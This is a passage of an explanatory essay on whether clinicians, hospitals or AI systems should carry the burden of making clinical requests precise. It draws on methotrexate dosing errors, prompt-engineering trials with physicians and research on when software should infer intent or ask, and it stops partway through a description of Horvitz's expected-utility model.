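# Who should bear the burden of stating intent precisely in clinical AI systems

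## What clinical software has to be told, and who can tell it

Clinicians delegate much of their work to computers through requests, such as drug orders, searches for last year's scan and questions about a dose. Patients now ask computers questions too. These requests usually leave out information the computer needs, because the person making them knows facts about the patient that they don't enter. Somebody has to supply that information, and the people who build, buy and study medical software disagree about who that should be.

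A single drug order illustrates most of that disagreement. A doctor treating a patient for rheumatoid arthritis types "methotrexate 15 mg" and leaves out how often to take it. According to the UK medicines regulator's 2020 notice *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, cancer regimens can require a daily dose, while rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease require one dose a week. Fifteen milligrams is an ordinary weekly dose, but it can kill a patient who takes it every day.

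The harm can come within days. London, Frasier and colleagues (2026), in *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error*, describe a 68-year-old woman who took 15 mg daily for five days, came to hospital vomiting and with painful mouth ulcers, and recovered after a four-day stay. They cite a study of 54 such errors in which no patient suffered organ dysfunction on a total below 37.5 mg. A patient taking 15 mg a day passes that total on the third day. In another series they cite, a quarter of 28 people hospitalised with low-dose methotrexate poisoning died. That series covered only patients ill enough to be admitted, so the risk of death from any one wrong order is far lower. The error isn't rare, however. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, cites an analysis sponsored by the Food and Drug Administration which suggests that up to four in every 1,000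 patients may take the drug daily by mistake.

The software could handle the missing frequency in four ways. It could guess, but "weekly", which is right for this patient, would under-treat a cancer patient on a daily regimen, and "daily", which suits most tablets, could kill this patient. It could refuse the order until the doctor adds a frequency. It could ask a clarifying question, such as "Weekly or daily?" or "What is this for?" Or it could read the record, find the arthritis there, and propose a weekly dose. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a study of language models (AI systems that read and write text) working with incomplete clinical evidence, sorts the options into deciding, asking and deferring. In the study, "asking" means drawing on a hidden file of facts about the patient, so it covers both questioning a person and checking the record. The difference matters in a clinic because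 questioning a person interrupts them.

The software can also take a middle course by going ahead and stating its assumption. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) includes a prompt (the instructions given to a language model) that calls for focused questions where a missing fact could change the answer, and otherwise for useful guidance "with explicit assumptions where possible". For the methotrexate order, a model given this prompt might draft "15 mg once weekly, assuming this is for arthritis", which the doctor could quickly correct.

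The doctor could also have taken a few seconds to type "once a week, on Mondays, for rheumatoid arthritis". This is close to the guidance in the UK notice, under which prescribers should agree the day with the patient and write it out in full on the prescription.

### Underspecified and ambiguous requests

Intent here means the result a person wants from a request. The doctor's intent is to treat arthritis on the normal schedule, and the request is the three words that reached the computer. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a request can fall short of the intent behind it. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, so it is unclear which problem the user means to pose. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out something needed to solve it.

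"Methotrexate 15 mg" is underspecified because it gives the drug and the dose but not how often to take it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation that collects reports of drug errors, described a case of an ambiguous request in its 2018 article *Call to Action*. A pharmacy technician entering a telephone prescription for metolazone, a diuretic, searched by the first three letters of the name and the strength, 2.5 mg. Methotrexate also matched, and the technician selected it. The pharmacist missed the error, and the patient took methotrexate daily and died less than a month later.

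Huang and colleagues also define underspecification formally. They describe a problem as a set of variables, some constraints linking them, and the values known so far. The problem is underspecified if the remaining variables can be filled in, within the constraints, in ways that yield different answers. Its degree, *k*, is the smallest number of further variables whose values would always settle the answer. Suppose methotrexate had only two uses, arthritis (always weekly) and one cancer regimen (always daily), and we know the drug and dose but need the frequency. Both frequencies are still possible, so the order is underspecified. Learning the indication, the condition that the drug is meant to treat, would settle the frequency, so *k* is 1.

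A fact other than the one the doctor left out can close the gap. Here, the doctor omitted the frequency, but the diagnosis supplies it. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on what the receiver already has. The same three words are incomplete for a program that receives only the order, but complete or nearly so for one that also has the diagnosis. Huang and colleagues assume that every question is equally burdensome and that every gap can be closed, and they acknowledge that neither holds in practice.

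Underspecified requests are also harder to notice than ambiguous ones. Huang and colleagues point out that an ambiguous request contains its rival readings, whereas an omission leaves no trace. Users can rarely tell what information a model lacks, and the model can make a silent assumption, filling the gap with an unchecked value and producing a confident answer without flagging the guess. The difference is less clear outside the laboratory, though. The metolazone request was ambiguous and both drugs matched the search, but the wrong one still went through.

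*When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of underspecified medical questions, distinguishes between information missing from the request and gaps in the model's knowledge. A language model could reproduce every guideline on methotrexate and still be unable to determine whether this patient has arthritis or cancer. Better medical knowledge should help a system recognize that the dosing frequency matters, but it can't supply the diagnosis.

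### Slips and mistakes

The usual terms for explaining why the doctor left the frequency out come from the psychologist James Reason, whose 1990 definitions the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* quotes. In a slip, a person intends the right thing but does another. A lapse is the same kind of failure through forgetting, and most writers group it with slips. In a mistake, the person carries out the plan, but the plan is wrong. A lapse and a mistake can produce identical orders on the screen. A rheumatologist who has ordered weekly methotrexate for twenty years and forgets to write "weekly" has had a lapse. A new doctor who assumes that methotrexate is a daily tablet like most others, and sees no need to say so, has made a mistake.

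Slips and lapses call for different remedies from mistakes. They happen in familiar tasks that people perform without concentrating, and according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, training cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them less likely and less harmful. For mistakes, HSE recommends training. PSNet's *Systems Approach* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, makes the same distinction. It adds that slips are "vastly more common than mistakes", yet health care has typically responded to every error as if it were a mistake, with more teaching and supervision. *Call to Action* gives some support for this criticism. The Institute had reported harmful or fatal errors with daily methotrexate in more than 60 of its newsletters since 1996, and they were still happening in 2018.

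It is harder to say how much more common slips are. *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* (2023) reports interviews with 34 junior doctors, who described 105 of their own prescribing errors. Slips were the most frequent cause, but doctors presumably find it easier to admit to a moment's inattention than to not knowing the drug.

The pairing of training with mistakes also needs a qualification, because training addresses almost, but not quite, all of them. Teaching material from the University of Leeds gives two examples of mistakes caused by missing knowledge. One doctor prescribes penicillin without knowing that the patient once had a severe allergic reaction to it. Another prescribes Augmentin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy, without knowing that Augmentin contains a penicillin. A pharmacology lecture would help the second doctor but not the first, who needed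 a fact about the patient. Mistakes like the first doctor's look a good deal like underspecified requests. HSE itself warns against forcing every error into one category.

### Where the requests go

An electronic health record is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps and acts on patient data. Clinicians order drugs and tests through its order entry system, which is essentially a form with a box for each thing the pharmacy needs. A program can detect an empty box, but a filled box may still hold the wrong value. *Call to Action* reports that some systems list common methotrexate orders in both daily and weekly versions, and a clinician may choose the first line with the right dose without noticing that the frequency is wrong.

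At that point the software may show an alert, a warning about an order or a patient, but often it has none to show. Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach (2023), in *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*, surveyed Swiss pharmacies in early 2022 and found that 65 of 68 community pharmacies and 24 of 34 hospital pharmacies had no alert triggered by a daily dose of methotrexate. The pharmacists reported this themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. If those with an interest in safety were more likely to reply, as Brühwiler and colleagues suspect, such alerts were even rarer than reported.

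A language model takes free text, which makes it easier to use than a form, but omissions are easier to miss because there are no empty boxes to show them. Patients already ask general chatbots about symptoms and prescriptions. For clinicians, ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT for Healthcare can now access patient records, so a doctor can search a chart by asking a question in ordinary language. In *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*, Hughes (2026) describes a similar move by Epic, a large US maker of electronic health records, whose tool draws on the record during office visits and was first used at Ochsner Health in Louisiana. Two months later, Epic's AI agents became able to perform tasks in other companies' applications, as Landi (2026) reports in *Epic launches Connectors to link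 its AI tools with third-party apps*. A reader has some chance of catching a wrong assumption in an answer, but that chance may be smaller when the software carries out a task.

Scribes, the programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, are the oddest case. Their makers are extending them from notes to actions; *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Pennic, 2026) covers one such launch. Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*, asked six teams to turn recorded conversations into draft orders. In their worked example, the doctor tells a patient with heart failure "i want to put you on some lasix, 40 milligrams a day", and the system has to produce an order with the drug and dose, the reason, and the lines of dialogue it came from. The best team scored 81.8 out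 of 100 for finding the right orders without inventing others. Its model is now well out of date, so the score will have risen, but doctors in these recordings are still choosing their words for the patient. A doctor who says "Let's keep your methotrexate where it is" is putting it perfectly well for a consulting room, without composing a request to a computer.

### Who has the missing fact

The patient, the clinician, the hospital, or the software maker could carry the burden, and each has something the others lack.

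The best measurement of where missing facts can be found comes from AI scribes. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-drafted notes from 3,000 real primary-care visits with the finished notes and traced each missing fact to its source. About 33% of the missing facts, including doses and medical history, were only in the health record. Another 32% were examination findings and vital signs that nobody had said aloud. About 15% were in the transcript, but the drafting model had left them out. Cohen and colleagues estimate that asking the clinician a short question could recover about 47% of the missing facts. A language model assigned these causes, and notes aren't drug orders, so the proportions may not carry over. Still, it seems unlikely that any one party could supply all the missing facts.

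The clinician knows the diagnosis, the plan, and the examination findings. The patient knows what happens at home, including which day she takes the tablets, what she buys over the counter, and whether she understood the label. London and colleagues describe a woman whose weekly prescription was correct but who made the error herself. The hospital has the record and its own history of accidents, and it controls how its order screens are set up. Only the maker knows how the system treats a field left blank, and it can change that for every customer at once. The maker can also limit what the hospital can change. *Call to Action* notes that some order entry systems gave hospitals no option to edit the display that put daily and weekly methotrexate together.

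One death that the Institute reports involved nearly all of them. An elderly man with rheumatoid arthritis took methotrexate twice a week. When he was admitted to hospital, a physician recorded it as twice a day and made it an active order. A pharmacist noticed the daily dose but told the physician only that daily methotrexate had to go on the chemotherapy template, and the physician complied. Neither asked what the drug was for. An oncology pharmacist then talked to the patient, discovered the error and corrected the order, but didn't correct the home medication list. At discharge the physician carried the wrong entry forward, and the man took methotrexate twice daily for more than a week at a nursing facility before he was rehospitalised. He died about a week later. A system that read the record would have found "twice daily" and no missing information, although the patient knew the correct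 frequency throughout.

There are broadly three positions on who should make requests precise. The first is that users should learn to do it, because they know what they want and are responsible for the result. The second is that the system should infer what the user means from the request and the record, and ask when the meaning is unclear. The third is that the hospital should write the common requests in advance, so that a doctor who picks methotrexate for arthritis gets a weekly order without typing anything.

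People who disagree about who should state intent precisely disagree more about facts than about principle. The case for training users depends on their staying precise during a busy shift, when slips are most likely. The case for inference depends on systems being able to tell when something is missing, and on users continuing to read the questions they are asked. Writing requests in advance works only to the extent that patients resemble one another. The case for precise requests is especially hard to make for patients, who often don't know which facts matter. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports that when a patient has left out relevant context, obtaining it helps far more than improving the wording of the question.

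## The case for training clinicians to make precise requests

Clinicians know why they are making a request, but health records rarely contain that reason. A doctor who asks about diabetes drugs may be choosing a prescription, preparing a lecture or checking a colleague's plan, and the patient's chart looks the same in each situation. If only the clinician knows the purpose, the clinician has to state it, and medical schools and hospitals could teach people to state it well.

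Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Meskó (2023) argued in *Prompt Engineering as an Important Emerging Skill for Medical Professionals* that prompt engineering, which means writing and refining prompts, is an "essential" skill for health care. Because it requires no programming, Meskó would add it to medical degrees and postgraduate courses, and would have students learn practical tips before the curriculum covers the technical background. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provided a longer tutorial in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, arguing that small changes in wording can make an answer noticeably more or less accurate.

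Educators continue to call for this training. In *What Every Doctor Needs to Know About Talking to AI*, Heston (2026) describes colleagues who already use ChatGPT or Claude to look up drug interactions, summarise notes and draft letters, although hardly anyone has taught them how. In July, a primary-care journal published a primer, *Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models in Primary Care* (2026).

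Medicine already trains people to ask precisely. Junior doctors learn to put a specific question in a referral to a cardiologist, such as "Is this breathlessness cardiac?", instead of "Please see this patient". They learn to hand over patients in a fixed order, usually the situation, the background, their assessment and what they want done. A nurse who takes a drug order by telephone reads it back before acting. Writing precise requests to a language model looks like a small extension of these habits.

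The comparison is imperfect because each of these routines involves a second person who can object. The cardiologist can ring back, and the receiver does the read-back. Supporters of training can reply that precision therefore matters more with an AI model, which may well answer an incomplete question anyway.

A hospital can also start training clinicians next month, whereas it can't redesign ChatGPT and may wait years for a supplier to improve an order screen. Doctors would also keep the habit of stating what a drug is for when they change hospitals or software.

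Meskó's tutorial, now three years old, suggests that advice on how to make a request lasts longer than advice about a particular product. Meskó wrote that ChatGPT had no information from after November 2021 and couldn't draw on an individual's data, and explained where on the screen to find old conversations. The advice about data is out of date now that ChatGPT for Healthcare can read patient records. Meskó also advised readers to state the goal, the setting and the time period, and that advice is as useful as it was then.

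Responsibility is another reason to train clinicians. Doctors sign the orders, so it is reasonable to expect them to know what belongs in one. This argument is stronger for mistakes than for slips, which training does little to prevent.

### How to rewrite a vague request

To show what they would teach, Liu and colleagues rewrite the question "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" for a particular patient. Their final version is about 60 words long. The table lists each fact the doctor adds, what it changes, and where a computer might otherwise find it.

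| What the doctor adds | What it changes | Where else the fact could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, in a 50-year-old man | Rules out type 1, which always needs insulin | The health record |
| Ischaemic heart disease and stage 3 kidney disease, with a filtration rate of 50 | Favours drugs that protect the heart and kidneys | The health record |
| Cannot tolerate metformin | Removes the usual first drug | The health record, if someone entered it |
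| Use the 2023 American diabetes and international kidney guidelines | Sets the standard for the answer | A default that the hospital or maker sets |
| Compare the heart and kidney benefits of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists | Narrows the question to two classes of drug | Only the clinician |

The rewritten question is clearly better than the original because every added fact rules out answers that would have been right for some other patient. But most of these facts could come from the record, so a doctor who types them in is copying information the computer already has. Only the last row supports the argument for training, because nothing in the chart shows that the doctor is deciding between these two classes.

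The last row also takes the most medical knowledge to write. A doctor who didn't know that SGLT2 inhibitors can protect the kidneys would be unlikely to ask for the comparison, and that doctor probably needs the answer most. A precise request can also do harm if a detail in it is wrong. The American Diabetes Association revises its guidance every year, so a doctor who copies the tutorial's wording today is asking for outdated advice.

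Liu and colleagues expect first requests to need revision. They recommend reading the answer, deciding what is missing and correcting one fault at a time. They also suggest asking the model to criticise the request. In their example, a doctor asks about the symptoms and risk factors of pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever, and the model's reply lists the patient's age, other illnesses and a guideline as missing from the question. Meskó also recommends asking ChatGPT which prompt would get a better result. This advice is sensible, but it gives the system part of the job of making the request precise. A model that can list what is missing when a doctor asks could presumably do so unprompted.

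The tutorial goes further and recommends building prompts into the electronic health record so that software fills in the patient's details. The clinician would then mostly need to learn to state the purpose.

### Whether poor prompting explains the results

Much of the interest in training comes from a trial designed to test something else. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 US physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

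The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. GPT-4 on its own scored 92% on the same cases.

Goh and colleagues hadn't expected this. They had developed their own prompt over several attempts, following published advice, and submitted it with each case. They suggested that prompt quality might explain the gap, in which case doctors could learn to prompt better, or organisations could supply prompts in advance.

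Lack of practice is a plausible explanation for why the doctors in the trial lost the model's advantage. Of the 50 participants, 29 used the chatbot less than once a month, had tried it only once or had never tried it. Among the more frequent users, those with GPT-4 scored about 5 points higher than those without, while the less frequent users gained nothing, as we would expect if practice helps. But the interval for that difference ran from −7 to 16, and people who choose to use a chatbot more often probably differ from their colleagues in other ways too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial never tested why the doctors lost the advantage. They may have prompted badly, or settled on a first impression and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it.

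Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, examined chat logs from 95 cases in this trial and 158 in a follow-up trial about treatment decisions. They sorted them by how much of the written case the doctor had entered. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others pasted selected parts, wrote their own summary, or typed a few words as they would into a search engine. Siden and colleagues expected that entering more would lead to higher scores, but none of the four approaches did better than the others.

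Doctors who pasted the whole case into GPT-4 gave it nearly the same information as the researchers did, but performed no better than colleagues who typed a short query. This is evidence against the theory that doctors simply ask badly. Much of the loss may happen later, when doctors read the answer and decide what to do with it.

The finding has limits, though. The doctors chose their own approach, and if they tended to paste in whole cases when they were stuck, that would hide a benefit of giving more information. Siden and colleagues also couldn't reliably classify how doctors worded their instructions, so they tested only the amount of information.

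Their interviews with 22 physicians better support the case for some basic training. A few newcomers discovered only during the session that they could paste in long passages. One doctor left material out for fear of overwhelming the chatbot. Another had "a hard time knowing how to communicate what I need". An hour of instruction would probably fix most of these problems.

A more serious problem is that these trials, including Goh's, barely test the kind of request that causes trouble in a hospital. A request such as "Methotrexate 15 mg" goes wrong because a fact is missing. In the trials, each written case already contained the history, the examination and the test results, so even a careless doctor could copy and paste all of it. Doctors on a ward have no such page to paste.

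The benefit of access to GPT-4 also depends on the task. The follow-up trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases about what to do next for a patient. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't necessarily outscore GPT-4 alone.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes how another team responded to Goh's result by building a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with the doctor on a diagnosis. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors did better with this version than with conventional resources, whether they saw the model's opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors' weak prompting is therefore a reason to train them only if training works better, or costs less, than changing the tool.

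GPT-4 is also several generations old. Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes a later study in which a language model outperformed physicians on a range of reasoning tasks, some with real emergency-room data. Doctors who don't get the benefit of a current model are probably missing out on more than Goh's participants did.

### Trials with trained doctors

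A trial in Pakistan appears to strongly support training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 doctors who worked through up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points, compared with 2 in Goh's trial. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi teaches, the model was GPT-4o and the doctors had completed 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the model's errors.

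However, Qazi's team trained all the doctors before randomising who could use the model, so the 27.5 points measure how much GPT-4o helps a trained doctor. To find out how much the training helps, researchers would have to give everyone the model and randomise who takes the course. Qazi's team concludes in the abstract that the result underlines "the critical need for AI education", which is more than this design can support.

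The doctors in Pakistan had the course and gained far more from the model than those in Goh's trial. Training may account for some of the larger gain, but we can't tell how much from these figures because too much else differed between the trials. Qazi's team used a newer model in another country, and their control group scored 43%, compared with 74% in Goh's trial, which left much more room for improvement.

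The trained doctors still scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone, so the course did not enable them to get everything the model had to offer. But LUMS reports that they outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seems to have missed.

A single 75-minute session can't show how long the effects of such training last. Giving 500 doctors twenty hours of training each would take a hospital 10,000 working hours, before any refreshers or new staff. That might be worthwhile, but the hospital would want to know that the doctors still prompt differently a year later. Hospitals already face a similar problem in training staff on electronic health records.

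### Content and technique

Courses in prompting teach both what content to include, such as the patient's kidney function or the purpose of the question, and techniques for arranging a prompt so that the model reasons better. Liu and colleagues cover seven of these techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to work through its reasoning step by step, and few-shot prompting, which shows it some worked examples first.

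The evidence that prompting technique helps is mixed at best. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested a package called MedPrompt on 36 textbook cases, each divided into stages. MedPrompt combines both of these techniques and asks each question several times, reordering the answer options each time. With the package, GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing the possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. The other two models, from Google and Meta, also improved at choosing tests with the same version of the package, but each got markedly worse at another task.

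Chai and Zomorrodi's study was small and few of the differences were statistically significant, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. The models it tested are well behind current ones. No clinician is going to assemble something like MedPrompt between patients, so the study tested what an engineer might do rather than what a doctor would type.

But other tests of technique give similar results. *PsychBench* (2025), a set of psychiatric tasks, found that step-by-step prompts lowered both accuracy on the primary diagnosis and average scores for choosing medication. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (Berghea, Berghea and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of four versions of step-by-step prompting on five models, which found no significant difference between the versions. Layout seems to matter even less. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language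 Models* (2026), the models' rankings of preventive services had an average correlation with physicians' rankings of 0.84 when the prompt was a single paragraph and 0.85 when it used bullet points.

These results weaken the claim that the skill carries across products, at least for technique. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that techniques work differently on different models and need testing on each one. A software maker, or perhaps a large hospital, could reasonably do that testing, but it makes little sense to ask thousands of doctors to do it individually and repeat it whenever the supplier updates the model.

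Simple advice about content may hold up better. Berghea and colleagues describe a study by Rebitschek and others in which three chatbots met less than half of the standard for evidence-based medical information, even with carefully prepared prompts. But reminding users to ask about the possible consequences of a medical action improved the information they received. This reminder takes seconds to teach and would make sense with any model.

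### What clinicians actually type

Training also assumes that clinicians write short, simple prompts because they don't know how to write better ones. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this. They watched 12 US clinicians work through two complicated hospital cases with a language model. In one case, a woman with a lung transplant, pneumonia, failing kidneys and a severe penicillin allergy needed an antibiotic.

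In 86% of the encounters, clinicians used the model to look something up. They typed queries like "recommended vancomycin dosing adjustments in CKD" (chronic kidney disease) and rarely asked the model to compare treatments. One participant decided on a complete antibiotic plan aloud before asking about the dose.

Several clinicians knew that the model could do more. One said "I'm deliberately keeping it focused, because otherwise it gives me too much", and another didn't want it to drive the reasoning. They wanted a fact and asked for it, so their prompts weren't necessarily poor. The clinicians also gave the model rich detail about the case in 82% of encounters, so a course on adding context would have taught most of them something they already did.

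Rahdari and colleagues then came closer to what supporters of training have in mind by requiring five of the 12 clinicians to write a note to a specialist, summarising the case and asking a question, before using the model. The note became the prompt. These clinicians engaged more closely with the answers. They checked whether the model had identified the main problem, and one objected that the model's first step should have been to give the patient oxygen.

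This gives some support to the idea that medicine's existing habits carry over to computers. A consultation note already requires a doctor to state the problem and the help they want, and the clinicians needed no lesson in prompt engineering to write one. But only five clinicians took part, and the researchers didn't measure whether their decisions improved. The task also made them write the note. Without that requirement, they might have gone back to typing "vancomycin dosing", especially on a busy day.

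### Training to check the answer

Courses usually teach clinicians both to make precise requests and to check the answers, as the trials in Pakistan did, but these skills protect against different errors. A precise request reduces the chance that the model has to guess what the clinician means, while checking can catch a wrong answer whatever its cause, even when the request was clear.

The main obstacle to checking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. A second trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured it in 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course covering prompting and the critical evaluation of AI output. The researchers supplied GPT-4o's recommendations for six cases, so the trial barely tested the doctors' skill at prompting. For half of the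 doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Doctors could ignore the recommendations, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted them.

Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Assuming that both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the loss on the cases with errors was probably nearer 28 points. The proportion who put the right diagnosis first was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

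These are large effects in doctors who had recently learned that the model makes mistakes. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse, and the trial had no untrained group for comparison. But a hospital can't rely on a course like this to protect its doctors from bad advice.

Giving doctors more information for checking AI recommendations may not solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't remove the effect. Some medical schools are trying to start training earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do and then practised with a chatbot in a purpose-built exercise.

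More precise requests could even make checking harder. The rewritten diabetes question invites an answer that mentions the patient's kidneys and cites two guidelines, which looks more trustworthy than a general list of drugs even when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues tell clinicians to verify every output against the literature or a trusted database, but Rahdari's participants skimmed the answer in 70% of encounters, looking for a number or a drug name and stopping when they found it.

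Checking the draft order is also the best protection for a doctor who knows that methotrexate needs a frequency but forgets to type it. The doctor has to notice the word "daily" in the draft. But a doctor who reads dozens of orders in a shift, nearly all of them correct, can miss it.

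## The case for systems that infer what is meant and ask when unsure

A doctor who leaves "daily" out of a draft order usually knows the right frequency. People who want software to carry the burden of precision argue from cases like this one. They think the program should infer what the doctor most likely means from the order and the patient's record, and ask the doctor when those leave too much doubt.

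The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Norman, a psychologist who began as an engineer, objects to the phrase "human error" in *The Design of Everyday Things*. Machines require precise, accurate input, he argues, and "Humans are particularly bad at this", partly because other people keep interrupting them. He calls the resulting failures design errors. When someone says something unclear, the listener asks what they meant and the conversation continues, without anyone recording an error. Norman thinks machines should respond to users the same way, and should judge the quality of what people enter so that a simple slip doesn't end in disaster.

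Norman describes a keyboard on which pressing Return instead of Enter destroyed the last few minutes of work. The designer insisted that nobody else had complained, but when the two of them asked the company's employees, the employees said they often made the same mistake. They had never reported it because they knew which key to press and blamed themselves for missing it. Hospitals probably undercount poor requests for the same reason. A doctor who forgets to include "weekly" and notices two minutes later is unlikely to file a report.

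An even closer parallel is the Soviet probe Phobos 1, which was lost on its way to Mars in 1988. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands, and the shortened code triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground. The journal *Science* put the loss down to bad luck. Norman replied that if electrical noise had corrupted the signal, everyone would have blamed the engineers for leaving out error-checking, and that human error is at least as predictable as noise. A missing dose frequency is dangerous in much the same way, because the incomplete order can still look like one a computer can carry out.

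The best-known version of this argument is Reason's *Human error* (2000), which contrasts two approaches to error. The person approach blames forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and responds with retraining, posters and discipline. The system approach assumes that people will err even in the best organisations, and changes the conditions they work in. Reason cites a finding from aircraft maintenance, which is hands-on work like medicine, that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. The same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty, and "it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes". Reason compares individual errors to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many are swatted, and recommends draining the swamp, which in a hospital includes time pressure, understaffing and fatigue. In PSNet's *In Conversation With...Donald A. Norman, PhD* (2006),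 Norman likewise argues that hospitals should be designed for skilled people who work tired and under pressure.

Reason's argument supports taking the burden off the individual, but it doesn't establish where the burden should go. A compulsory frequency box, a pharmacist's check and an order written in advance would all be system defences. The case for systems that infer what is meant and ask when unsure therefore needs a further reason.

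### Why the user can't just be more careful

Another reason is that people often can't tell what they have left out. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something you know. A rheumatologist prescribing a weekly drug may leave out "weekly" because it never occurs to them that someone else might not know it.

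Patients have the opposite problem: they don't know which facts matter. *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes interviews by Google researchers with 33 people about looking for health information online. One said they would "just kind of like throw all the words in there" and see what came back. Software that helps patients polish a prompt doesn't remove the problem. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) points out that with one such tool, the user still has to recognise what is missing.

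A good consultant asks for the details a question leaves out. If a family doctor calls a kidney specialist to find out whether a patient can take ibuprofen, the specialist will want to know how well the patient's kidneys work and what else the patient takes, and may need only those two answers. Schaekermann and Sayres also compare a chatbot to a consultant. Their experimental chatbot asks up to three questions at a time, gives its best answer so far alongside them, and explains how each reply has changed that answer. Most of the people they interviewed preferred a chatbot that asked first, but they lost interest when the questions were irrelevant or buried in long paragraphs.

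The analogy makes software look slightly better than it is. The specialist has years of practice in choosing questions and takes only a few such calls a day. An order entry system might question every doctor in the building dozens of times, and people stop reading questions that come too often.

Supporters also point to scale. When a developer programs a system to query methotrexate orders, it protects every patient whose doctor uses it, without the repeated courses needed to train doctors. This is probably the argument hospital managers find most appealing. But a bad guess about what doctors usually mean would reach every user just as quickly.

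### From a request to a decision

A system that infers intent starts by listing what the request could mean and how likely each reading is. Then it updates those probabilities with whatever else it has. Take the bare order for methotrexate 15 mg, and suppose that in this hospital 90% of such orders turn out to be weekly and 10% daily. The record lists rheumatoid arthritis and no cancer. Suppose that 80% of patients on weekly methotrexate have a record like that, compared with 1% of those on a daily regimen, perhaps because someone forgot to enter the cancer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by how well it fits the record:

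- weekly: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72
- daily: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The probability of "weekly" is therefore 0.72 ÷ 0.721, or about 0.9986.

Language models can do a rougher version of this in words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR, in which a model proposes several readings of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then evaluates possible actions under each reading. To judge a question, it samples a reading, simulates how a user who meant that would reply, and estimates how much the reply would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

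That leaves the matter of whether 0.9986 is sure enough.

### When to ask

The classic treatment, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

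Horvitz assigns a value, or utility, to each outcome. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal in question, then:

expected utility of acting = *p* × (utility of acting when the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting when the user doesn't)

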